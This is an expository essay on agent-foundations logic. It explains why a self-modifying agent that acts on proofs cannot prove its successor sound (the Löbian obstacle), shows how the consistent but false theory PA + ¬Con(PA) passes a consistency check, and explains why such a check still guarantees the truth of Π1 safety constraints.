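# Consistency checks as a proxy for soundness: consistent but false successor theories

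## Why a self-modifying agent would check that its successor's theory is consistent

In mathematical logic, a set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and sound if everything it proves about the ordinary whole numbers is true. Sound axioms are always consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but the converse fails. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic stay consistent when we add the false claim that those original axioms lead to a contradiction.

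The difference between consistency and soundness matters in agent foundations, a field that uses logic and decision theory to study idealised reasoning agents. Suppose an agent can rewrite its own program or build a second agent to carry on its work. Before doing so, it should have grounds for thinking that the successor will reason correctly. Ideally, it would prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, but Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out in the most natural case, where the successor reasons from the same axioms as its parent. Consistency then looks like a reasonable substitute.

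The usual formulation of the problem comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A tiling agent builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on. These agents are mathematical models that act on formal proofs.

### Theories, proofs and the numbers they describe

A theory here means a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. The by-laws of a tennis club are a loose parallel. If they require every member to pay a fee, and Ann is on the list of members, then Ann must pay a fee, even though nobody wrote that down. For software, the axioms might describe what each processor instruction does, and the theory would then include every provable fact about what a piece of code does when it runs.

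All the theories in this subject contain basic arithmetic. The weakest standard version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, whose seven axioms govern zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction, which says that if zero has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. This adds infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a program can still check whether any given sentence is one of them. Formulas, proofs and computer programs are all strings of symbols, and one can code any string as a number, so arithmetic can express "this program halts" and "this theory proves that sentence" as statements about numbers.

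A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking it line by line takes no insight. The complete record of a program's run can be checked in the same way, because each state of the machine follows from the state before it. If the record ends in a state marked "halted", it is in effect a proof that the program halts.

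A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Similarly, a program specification is inconsistent if it requires the program both to halt and to run forever on the same input. Logicians care about consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, so proving a sentence from its axioms is no evidence that the sentence is true.

Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. A consistent theory can still prove false sentences, just as a timetable can be free of contradictions and still list trains that don't run. If a theory for certifying software is sound, every program it proves to halt does halt.

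The ordinary natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with nothing further. Logicians call them the standard model of arithmetic. They are the possible readings of a step counter attached to a running program, so a program that halts does so at one of them, such as step 12 or step four billion. But the axioms of PA also fit nonstandard models, which contain all of these numbers plus extra elements larger than every one of them. No consistent theory of the kind discussed here can exclude such models, however many axioms one adds.

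### Claims that a single case can settle

Two simple forms of arithmetical sentence come up throughout. A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma one") is a claim that some number passes a mechanical test. The standard example is "this program eventually halts", where the number is a count of steps and the test is to run the program for that many steps and see whether it has halted. A single passed test proves the sentence, but no number of failed tests refutes it.

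A Π1 sentence ("pi one") is a claim that every number passes a mechanical test. An example is "this program never deletes the log file." A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but no finite run of passed tests is enough to prove it. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence, and vice versa.

Many claims about agents take one of these forms. The claim that a machine never does a certain kind of damage is typically Π1, if a computation can settle whether it has done the damage by any given time. The claim that the machine eventually completes a certain job is typically Σ1. "T proves φ" is also Σ1, because a proof of φ is a witness that a program can check. The sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of T by saying that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from T's axioms, so it is Π1.

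Basic arithmetic, even the weak theory Q, proves every true Σ1 sentence, a fact called Σ1-completeness. Suppose a program halts at step 4,207. Q can prove that the program has halted by that step, because Q can prove the result of any finite calculation, and so Q can prove that the program halts at some step. Σ1-completeness does not guarantee that a Σ1 sentence that a theory proves is true. It also does not extend to Π1 sentences, where the corresponding calculation would never end. Every consistent theory containing basic arithmetic leaves some true Π1 sentences unproved.

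### An agent that acts only on proofs

The simplest agent in this literature has a theory T and a goal G, and it may take an action only after proving in T that the action either achieves G or changes nothing of importance. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove in T that building it meets this criterion.

A more detailed version comes from Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, split the agent into two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The agent makes an observation o. The suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts, proposes an action a together with a formal proof in T of the inequality

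EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback),

where EU is the expected utility of taking an action after that observation, and the fallback is a default action that the designers supplied in advance, possibly just "do nothing". The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the fallback. The inequality is the target theorem, the thing the suggester has to prove to get its way. The agent never has to calculate the utilities, since a definition of EU in the language of the theory is enough to prove things about it.

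The design is attractive because its safety does not depend on the suggester. The agent departs from its default action only if the suggester proves that the proposed action is at least as good. A stupid suggester that produces no valid proofs therefore leaves the agent with the default, and even a brilliant or malicious one cannot move the agent without such a proof. Anyone who accepts that the theorems of T are true should therefore accept that the agent does no worse than its default. The trouble comes from assuming that those theorems are true.

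In this model, an action determines both what the machine does to the outside world and its resulting internal state. Rewriting the code and leaving it alone are therefore both ordinary actions, and the agent has to justify keeping its current code by the same standard as a complete redesign.

Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to assume that agents would rely on formal proof alone, but they defend the assumption on two grounds. Formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code, especially when a designer needs very high confidence in some property of the code. They also expect many of the same difficulties to arise in frameworks without formal proofs. The idea of requiring proofs is still current in programming-language research. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that programs able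 to modify themselves should have to supply proofs along with their modifications.

### Where the argument needs the successor to be right

Suppose the parent reasons in a theory T and is considering building a successor of the same design that reasons in a theory T′, which may or may not be the same as T. The parent needs a proof in T of the target theorem for this action. The following argument is a slightly rearranged version of the one Fallenstein and Soares give.

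1. T proves that the expected utility of building the successor is an average. For each observation o′ that the successor might make, one takes the utility of the action it would choose in response, and weights that by the probability of o′. (One further term covers the chance that outside interference stops the machine from running as designed.)
2. T proves that this average would be at least as high as the utility of the parent's own fallback if the successor did nothing except use its new fallback. This is an assumption about the situation: the new default is no worse than the old one.
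3. From the successor's source code, T proves that for every o′ the successor either takes its fallback action or has found a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good as the fallback.
4. Where the successor takes the fallback, its action is trivially as good as the fallback.
5. Where the successor acts on a proof, T yields the statement "T′ proves that the chosen action is at least as good as the fallback". The parent needs the statement "the chosen action is at least as good as the fallback".
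6. Given that inequality in every case, the average in step 1 is at least as high as the one in step 2, and the target theorem follows.

Everything here is routine except step 5. The parent has a fact about what T′ proves and needs a fact about utilities. To cross over, it needs the assurance that whatever the successor proves is true, and it needs that assurance inside T. The natural way to write it down is as a collection of axioms or theorems of T, one for each sentence φ:

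if T′ proves φ, then φ.

The soundness schema for T′, also called a reflection principle, consists of all statements of the form "if T′ proves φ, then φ". One instance is "if T′ proves that the new program never deletes the log file, then the new program never deletes the log file". Fallenstein and Soares use a slightly stronger form, "for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)", because the parent has to cover all of the successor's possible observations and actions in one general statement.

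Arithmetic cannot express "everything T′ proves is true" as a single axiom. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, soundness therefore has to be expressed as a schema with infinitely many instances.

In the finite model, the parent could in principle avoid the schema by running the successor on every possible observation and verifying each proof itself, which would remove the problem in step 5 for those proofs. But the parent would then have done all of the successor's thinking in advance and would have little reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that a parent not have to predict exactly what its successor will do. They called this the Vingean principle, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein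 and Soares on the resulting problem under the name "Vingean reflection". Nik Weaver makes the same point in terms of delegation in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013): sanctioning one particular judgement is easier than delegating, because an agent that delegates has to affirm beforehand every judgement the second agent might make.

### What the theorems of Gödel and Löb rule out

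The obvious first choice for the successor's theory is the agent's own, T′ = T, but two theorems make this difficult. Most changes an agent would want to make to itself, such as a faster search or a better memory, don't involve its axioms, so it should be able to keep those axioms.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic (PA has more than enough) does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

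Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence φ, any such theory T proves the instance of the soundness schema "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ. The theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Löb's *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that it is. Löb credited the more general theorem that now carries his name to the paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

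Together these results show why no consistent theory can have the soundness schema for itself. Take φ to be the sentence 0 = 1. The corresponding instance is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T refutes 0 = 1, this instance lets T prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. That is a proof of Con(T), so T is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Löb's theorem covers the other instances, including those about sentences T has not settled. It shows that T can prove the instance for φ only if T proves φ, so a theory with the whole schema for itself proves every sentence. In the agent model, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would prove that every possible action of the successor is at least as good as its fallback, so the verifier would approve anything.

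The agent could instead keep a theory that mathematicians already accept, such as the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, without adding the schema. The argument then stops at step 5, so the agent cannot use it to justify even a harmless rewrite that leaves its axioms unchanged. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem holds in logics of knowledge, with "the agent knows φ" in place of "T proves φ", whenever the notion of knowledge satisfies certain conditions.

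A parent can avoid this problem if its axioms are stronger than its successor's. Fallenstein and Soares describe a tower of theories that starts from T₀ = ZFC, where each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. A parent reasoning in T₇ can complete step 5 for a successor reasoning in T₆. That successor can do the same for one reasoning in T₅, but after seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer use the argument. Each generation also reasons from weaker axioms than the last. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this very satisfactory, and others have looked for theories that could support an endless series of successors.

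### The consistency check

An agent that cannot establish the whole soundness schema for its successor's theory T′ might check only the schema's most basic consequence. The instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T′). This suggests a rule, the consistency check, which licenses a successor if its theory contains basic arithmetic and is shown to be consistent. In the proof-based setting, "shown" means that the parent has a proof of Con(T′) in its own theory. The Alignment Forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* comes close to this idea when it describes the usual line of successors as a descending chain of formal systems "in which each can prove the next one consistent". The tower in the previous paragraph provides much more than that, since each of its theories has the full schema for the one below.

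The consistency check has some advantages. It replaces infinitely many sentences with one, which gives a proof search a definite target. That sentence is Π1, so if it is false, listing the proofs of T′ will produce a contradiction after finitely many steps. The check never labels a sound theory inconsistent, although a sound theory can fail to pass because the parent lacks a proof that it is consistent. The check also excludes the worst kind of successor, an inconsistent one, which could prove the target theorem for any action.

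Consistency proofs are also often available. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond the natural numbers, and ZFC easily proves Con(PA). Most simply, a parent can have Con(T′) as an axiom.

A parent may be strong enough to prove that its successor's theory is consistent but too weak to prove that it is sound, even when practically every mathematician takes that theory to be sound. Suppose the parent's theory is PA + Con(PA) and the successor's is PA. Con(PA) is an axiom of the parent's theory, so the successor passes the check. Now consider the instance of the soundness schema in which φ is ¬Con(PA), the claim that PA is inconsistent: "if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)". The parent's axioms refute ¬Con(PA), so if the parent could prove this instance, it could also prove that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). But that is equivalent to the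 consistency of PA + Con(PA), the parent's own theory. By Gödel's theorem, the parent cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the instance either.

The check does not fully remove the Löbian obstacle. A consistent parent still cannot approve a successor that uses the parent's own theory T, since that would require a proof of Con(T) in T. Nor can it approve a successor with a recognizably stronger theory, because the consistency of that theory would imply the consistency of T. The check helps when the parent's theory is stronger than the successor's, because the parent then has less to prove than if it had to establish soundness.

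If T′ passes the consistency check, the parent can conclude that when the successor finds a proof in T′ that some action is at least as good as its fallback, as in step 5, T′ does not also prove the opposite. This does not establish that the action is at least as good as the fallback, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

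## How a consistent theory can assert a falsehood

The standard example of a consistent theory with a false theorem takes one line to define. Start with the axioms of PA and add ¬Con(PA), the claim that PA is inconsistent:

U = PA + ¬Con(PA).

Everything that follows assumes that PA is consistent. Almost every mathematician accepts this because they take PA to be sound. PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Anyone who doubts that PA is consistent has no reason to call U either consistent or false.

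### Building the theory

P(n) means "n codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". A program can check whether P(n) holds for any particular n. Con(PA) is the sentence "for every n, not P(n)". U is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), which is the Σ1 sentence "for some n, P(n)".

The argument that this extra axiom creates no contradiction has four steps.

1. Suppose that U proved a contradiction.
2. The proof would use some axioms of PA together with ¬Con(PA). PA would therefore prove that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction.
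3. Deriving a contradiction from a claim is a way of proving the claim's negation. PA would therefore prove Con(PA).
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if it is consistent. So U proves no contradiction.

U's extra axiom is nevertheless false, because PA is consistent and so no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. The consistency of PA also implies that U is consistent.

U passes the consistency check, too. A program can list U's axioms, and U contains basic arithmetic. The proof of Gödel's theorem is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then U is consistent". A parent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) can combine this with its extra axiom to prove Con(U). The check then allows a successor that reasons in U, even though U's extra axiom is the negation of the parent's.

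### What U proves

U has ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that PA is inconsistent. It also proves that U itself is inconsistent. Every axiom of PA is an axiom of U, so any proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms is also a proof from U's. PA can prove this, so U can too, which lets U derive ¬Con(U) from ¬Con(PA).

Some of the false theorems are about ordinary software. One concerns a program that tests P(n) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts at the first number that passes. U proves that this program halts, but it actually runs forever. U also proves "PA proves φ" for every sentence φ, including 2 + 2 = 5, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

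A theory can prove its own inconsistency and still be consistent. It is inconsistent only if there is a proof of a contradiction from its axioms. The sentence ¬Con(U) is the claim that U has such a proof. Proving this claim doesn't produce one, and in this case there is none. Similarly, a register with no conflicting entries can contain the false entry "two entries in this register conflict".

Deriving an actual contradiction from ¬Con(U) would require the additional step "if U proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". U does not prove this instance of its soundness schema, and in fact refutes it, because U proves both that U proves 0 = 1 and that 0 ≠ 1.

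If a theory of this kind proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. But if it proves its own inconsistency, it may really be inconsistent, in which case it proves everything, or it may be consistent, like U, and have a false theorem.

### A number that is none of the numbers

U does have a defect that comes close to inconsistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each particular number, that this number lacks it. (The Greek letter omega stands for the endless sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on.)

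For U, the relevant property P is that of coding a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. U proves that some number has P, because that is its extra axiom. Since PA is consistent, no natural number actually has P. For each number, a finite calculation confirms this, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation. U contains PA, so for each number U also proves that it lacks P.

The denials and the extra axiom cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, so an ω-inconsistent theory always proves something false, though some ω-consistent theories do too. But the denials and the axiom don't lead to a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the denials. If a proof uses the denials for all numbers up to a billion, for example, they are still compatible with the claim that some number has the property, since that number might be larger than a billion.

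To refute its extra axiom, U would have to prove Con(PA), the sentence "for every n, not P(n)". U proves every instance of this sentence, but no rule of proof allows the general claim to be inferred from infinitely many instances.

### What makes the axioms of U true together

The axioms of U are false of the ordinary numbers but true of another structure. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model, a structure in which all of them hold. This is his completeness theorem, which is separate from the incompleteness theorems he found a year later. First-order axioms of arithmetic can generalise about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers, and the axioms of PA and U are first-order. Since U is consistent, it has a model, and in that model some element b has the property P.

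For each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on, U proves that it lacks the property, so the element b cannot be any of them. It must be one of the extra elements that a nonstandard model contains, and so it is larger than every ordinary number. Dean (2020), in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, compares b to a point at infinity in geometry.

Within the model, b meets every condition that arithmetic places on the code of a proof. Each line of the "proof" is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the last line is 0 = 1. But the number of symbols in it is one of the extra elements, so someone who read it from the beginning, one symbol at a time, would never reach the end. The program that searches for a contradiction in PA likewise "halts" in the model, but at a step that comes after every step a physical machine could take.

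The induction axioms do not exclude b. Zero is an ordinary number, and n + 1 is ordinary whenever n is, so induction on the property of being ordinary would prove that every element is ordinary. But PA has induction axioms only for properties that the language of arithmetic can express, and in a nonstandard model no formula picks out exactly the ordinary numbers.

Dean recounts that Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 how to define a nonstandard model within PA and prove in PA that each axiom of U holds in it. This gives a second proof that U is consistent, because the definition would translate any contradiction derived in U into a contradiction in PA.

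U is true of its own models, which raises the question of whether it should be called false. Dean discusses a related worry from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, that if Con(PA) holds in one model and fails in another, consistency itself may seem to depend on the choice of model. Dean builds his answer from the views of Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays, starting with Feferman's result. Someone who reasons in PA can see that the model contains the numbers they began with, followed by additional elements, and that b is one of the additions. The model therefore gives no reason to doubt the original meaning of "proof", which is a finite list that one can check. The same answer applies to programs. "This program halts" is a claim about the steps a machine could reach by running, so a halting step that comes after all of those doesn't make the claim true.

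### The general recipe

The method that produces U can produce any number of consistent but false theories. It adds the axiom "this program halts" to PA, where the program never halts but PA cannot prove that it never halts.

Suppose a program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. Adding the axiom "this program halts" to PA gives a consistent theory, because if the axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove that the program never halts. The axiom is still false, since the program runs forever. The theory is also ω-inconsistent: for each number n, it proves that the program has not halted by step n, yet it also proves that the program halts at some step. If the program is one that searches for a contradiction in PA, the resulting theory is U.

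Alan Turing's 1936 work guarantees that there are many other suitable programs. Suppose PA could prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. One could then solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program halts, by running the program while listing the theorems of PA. Eventually either the program would halt or the statement that it never halts would appear in the list. That statement could be trusted, because if the program did halt, PA would prove that too and would be inconsistent. But Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem.

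The method also works for theories other than PA. ZFC is much stronger, but if it is consistent, then ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is a consistent theory with a false axiom. Adding Con(PA) to PA excludes the axiom ¬Con(PA), but the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so adding the claim that it is inconsistent again gives a consistent theory with a false axiom. The method still applies however many true axioms are added in this way, as long as a program can list the theory's axioms.

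Theories of this kind can also be hard to recognise. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could search for an exception and halt if it found one. Consider the theory PA plus "this search halts". If the conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, the theory is consistent and false. If PA can prove the conjecture, the theory is inconsistent. If the conjecture is false, PA can already prove the added axiom. Nobody knows which of these cases holds.

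### Hilbert's criterion and Gödel's objection

The mathematician David Hilbert once proposed consistency as the criterion of truth. In 1899 he published new axioms for geometry, and the logician Gottlob Frege wrote to him with objections. Their exchange lasted from December 1899 to September 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*. Frege held that axioms are truths, and that we know the axioms of geometry through spatial intuition. Since truths cannot contradict one another, he saw no need for a separate proof that the axioms were consistent.

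Hilbert replied on 29 December 1899 that he had always held the reverse. If arbitrarily chosen axioms and all their consequences are free of contradiction, he wrote, then the axioms are true and the things they define exist. He added, in the translation Dean quotes, "This is for me the criterion of truth and existence."

Frege answered by supposing we knew that "a is an intelligent being", "a is omnipresent" and "a is omnipotent", together with all their consequences, did not contradict one another. He asked whether we could then infer that there is an omnipotent, omnipresent, intelligent being. Dean points out that the three sentences are easily shown to be consistent as they stand, because logic places no restriction on what the words mean. One can let a be the Empire State Building and interpret all three predicates so that they apply to it.

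Arithmetic provides a clearer counterexample. PA + Con(PA) and U are both consistent, but they contradict each other, so they cannot both be true of the same numbers. Hilbert does not seem to have considered such cases in 1899. In *simultaneous truth of consistent statements*, a post to a foundations of mathematics mailing list, Mathias (2000) reads Hilbert's letter as treating mathematics as one complete theory that is discovered piece by piece. He finds no sign in it that one might have to choose between consistent additions that conflict with one another.

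Dean notes that Hilbert may have meant something closer to truth in some structure than to unqualified truth. In the same letter Hilbert gave the example "every equation has a root", which is false of the real numbers but true of the complex numbers. On this more charitable reading, the completeness theorem proved him right about first-order axioms thirty years later, and U is not a counterexample, because it is true in its nonstandard models. But truth in some structure is of little use to an agent that needs to know whether a program on an actual machine will halt.

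By the 1920s Hilbert wanted to justify the abstract, infinitary parts of mathematics by proving them consistent, using only elementary reasoning about finite objects. John von Neumann presented this programme at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. According to the summary of his address in *Almost von Neumann, Definitely Gödel* (Formica, 2011), consistency was supposed to guarantee that the abstract methods would never prove anything false about finite matters. This holds for Π1 sentences, as a University of Birmingham web page on Hilbert's programme explains, but it fails for Σ1 sentences.

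Gödel made this objection at the discussion that closed the conference on 7 September. He argued that the formalists needed their abstract axioms to make no false statement provable, but customarily replaced this requirement with consistency. He denied that the two were equivalent. Even a system already proved consistent might prove that some number has a certain checkable property (the negation of Goldbach's conjecture is a statement of this kind), while informal reasoning established that no number does.

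Gödel then announced that such cases arise. If classical mathematics is consistent, there are true statements of the same type as Goldbach's conjecture that it cannot prove. By adding the negation of such a statement to the axioms, he said, "one obtains a consistent system in which a contentually false proposition is provable" (in the translation that Formica quotes). A proposition is "contentually false" if it is false as a statement about the actual numbers.

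The discussion was edited before it appeared in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 1931, so Gödel may not have used exactly these words on the day. But the idea was older than the printed text. In *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, an edition of Gödel's shorthand notebooks, von Plato finds that Gödel had described his undecidable sentences before the conference as having "the character of Goldbach or Fermat". Von Plato takes this to suggest that a system can prove every numerical instance of such a sentence and still be consistent when one adds the sentence's negation. The extended system is then ω-inconsistent.

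Taking Con(PA) as the true but unprovable statement in Gödel's remark gives the construction of U. Gödel did not mention consistency statements at Königsberg, but in a later draft of a letter to von Neumann he said that he had finished a manuscript containing the unprovability of consistency before he left for the conference. Von Neumann, who according to Formica was the only mathematician there to take up the announcement, worked out the same result for himself and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November. By then Gödel had submitted his own paper.

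Theories like U also show why Gödel's 1931 incompleteness proof needed an assumption stronger than consistency. His original proof had relied on a definition of truth and on the claim that every theorem of the system is true. After Königsberg, as von Plato shows, he removed the concept of truth from the proof and assumed ω-consistency instead. The proof uses a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. For a theory like U, PA proves that this sentence is also equivalent to the theory's consistency. Since U proves ¬Con(U), it refutes its own Gödel sentence, so the sentence is decidable in U even though U is consistent. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed how to construct, for any consistent theory containing basic arithmetic, U included, a different sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

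## What a consistent theory cannot get wrong

The false theorems of U in the last section, such as "this program halts", are all Σ1 sentences. U proves no false Π1 sentence, and neither does any other consistent theory containing basic arithmetic. So if a successor passes the consistency check, we can trust its proofs that a program never halts, but not its proofs that a program halts.

### A false "never" leads to a contradiction

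Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic. Then T is consistent if and only if every Π1 sentence it proves is true.

To see why, suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence, "for every n, A(n)", where A is a mechanical test.

1. Since the sentence is false, some particular number k fails the test.
2. Running the test on k is a finite calculation, so T proves "not A(k)".
3. T also proves A(k), because A(k) is an instance of the general claim.
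4. T is therefore inconsistent.

The converse is immediate, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

For example, suppose T proves that a program never deletes the log file, but the program deletes it at step 312. T can also prove what happens in the first 312 steps, including the deletion, so T is inconsistent. This is true even if nobody ever writes out the second proof. A theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence and still be consistent, because no single case refutes the sentence.

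A parent agent can use this argument because it can be carried out inside PA. Suppose the parent's theory contains PA and proves Con(T′), where T′ is the successor's theory. Then, for any Π1 sentence π, the parent can prove that if T′ proves π, then π. If T′ proved π and π were false, T′ would also prove ¬π by checking a counterexample, and so would be inconsistent. Con(T′) is just the instance of the soundness schema for 0 = 1, but it implies the instances for all Π1 sentences.

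Logicians treat this equivalence as standard. *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (2019) uses it in passing, and Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, state a more general result whose lowest case is this equivalence. They note that elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, is enough to prove it.

The equivalence doesn't mean that T proves every true Π1 sentence, so a successor may be unable to prove that a safe program is safe.

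### The "real" statements of Hilbert's programme

Hilbert relied on the same argument in the 1920s. As Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Hilbert divided the formulas of mathematics into "real" and "ideal" ones. Real formulas express facts about concrete numerals that one can check directly. He added the rest, the ideal formulas, so that the usual laws of logic would hold for infinite collections. One such law is that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it.

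Hilbert counted a bounded search as checkable. His example was the claim that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, where p is a particular large prime, which only abbreviates a long but finite list of alternatives. A general statement such as 1 + n = n + 1 was harder to classify, because "one cannot, after all, try out all numbers". Hilbert treated it as a hypothetical judgement, which becomes an assertion once somebody supplies a numeral. The consistency of a formal system is the same kind of general statement, since it means that no given list of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction.

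In 1928 Hilbert used the counterexample argument to conclude that such general statements are true if the ideal theory that proves them is consistent. Someone who distrusted infinite sets could therefore accept such a statement even if its proof used them, as long as the consistency proof did not.

Historians disagree about how central this was to Hilbert's plans. Zach counts only formulas without variables as real, while Michael Detlefsen also includes the general ones. *Hilbert's "Verunglueckter Beweis," the first epsilon theorem, and consistency proofs* points out that Hilbert and Bernays almost always described the goal simply as consistency. It credits von Neumann with being the first, in 1931, to present the goal as a proof that the real theorems are true.

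*The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (Kripke, 2021) emphasises that Hilbert's own method would have established more than consistency. The method replaced each claim that some number has a property A with a claim about a term, εx A(x), which stands for a number with that property if there is one. Hilbert's school then tried to replace all such terms in a proof with numerals that made every line true. If this always worked, no proof could end in a contradiction, and whenever the system proved a Σ1 sentence, the method would produce a number that made the sentence true.

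U illustrates the difference between the two results. Its extra axiom, in Hilbert's notation, is the claim that the number εx P(x) codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. No numeral makes this true, so the method would fail for U even though U is consistent. Kripke also notes that the usual consistency proofs for PA, starting with Gentzen's, show that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence. The consistency check loses this information because it requires only a proof of Con(T′), and Con(T′) is true for both PA and U.

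According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, most logicians take Gödel's work to show that nobody can carry out Hilbert's programme. The finitary consistency proofs that the programme called for do not exist. But the step from consistency to true general statements is still valid, because it does not depend on how we know the theory is consistent.

### U proves no new "never" claims

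A consistent theory can prove true Π1 sentences that PA cannot. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA). But every Π1 sentence that U proves is already a theorem of PA, so U's false axiom yields no new ones.

In *Extensional Independence*, Kurahashi and Visser (2025) give a short proof that covers many theories besides PA. They report that Per Lindström traced the result to a 1962 paper by Georg Kreisel. The proof for U goes as follows.

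1. Suppose U proves a Π1 sentence π. In other words, PA proves π once we add ¬Con(PA) as an axiom.
2. Turning this around, PA + ¬π proves Con(PA).
3. The sentence ¬π is Σ1, so PA can prove "if ¬π is true, then PA proves ¬π". The theory PA + ¬π therefore proves both that PA is consistent and that PA proves ¬π. It follows that PA does not prove π.
4. But if PA does not prove π, then adding ¬π to PA creates no contradiction. So PA + ¬π proves that PA + ¬π is consistent.
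5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + ¬π is therefore inconsistent.
6. So PA proves π.

Kurahashi and Visser mention that the result also follows from Feferman's work, which gives a more visual explanation. If U proves that every number passes a test, then every number in the model of U that Feferman defined within PA passes it, including the original numbers. A finite calculation on an original number gives the same result inside the model as outside it, so PA proves that all the original numbers pass.

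An agent that reasons in PA and an agent that reasons in U can prove exactly the same claims about what a program never does. An examiner who compared only these claims could not tell the two theories apart.

Other false axioms can lead to new theorems of this form. Rosser's construction gives a sentence ρ for PA that means, roughly, "for every proof of ρ, there is a smaller proof of ¬ρ". PA proves neither ρ nor ¬ρ. Since ρ has no proof, it is true, and PA + ¬ρ is a consistent theory with a false axiom. Kurahashi and Visser point out that ¬ρ has a Π1 consequence that PA alone does not prove, namely that any proof of ¬ρ comes after some proof of ρ. This is true because PA does not prove ¬ρ. The consistency of PA + ¬ρ also guarantees that this consequence is true, even though ¬ρ is false.

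### Sorting goals by their logical form

A consistent theory can sometimes prove that an agent will meet a goal when in fact it won't. Whether this can happen depends on the form of the sentence that expresses the goal, as the cases below show.

| Goal | Form | Can a consistent theory be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature never exceeds the limit | Every step passes a test (Π1) | No |
| Every request gets an answer within 500 steps | Every step passes a test (Π1) | No |
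| The task is done by step 1,000,000 | A finite calculation settles it | No |
| The task is eventually done | Some step passes a test (Σ1) | Yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | For every request, some step passes a test | Yes |

The second and last goals differ only in the time limit. A request that goes unanswered for 500 steps is a counterexample to the second goal, but no finite wait can refute the last one, because the answer might still come. U can be wrong about the last goal if, for example, a machine answers its requests only after a search for a contradiction in PA has ended. U proves that the search ends, and so that every request gets an answer, but in fact the search never ends and no request is answered.

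A pure safety constraint usually has the form of the first goal. For such constraints, the consistency check is an exact test rather than a proxy for soundness, because it excludes every successor theory that proves a false statement of this form. If the truth of these theorems is the only concern, requiring full soundness adds no protection.

This protection requires that a computation can determine whether the agent has violated the constraint by a given time. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the example "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t, a finite calculation can determine whether the world still exists at time t, so the goal is Π1.

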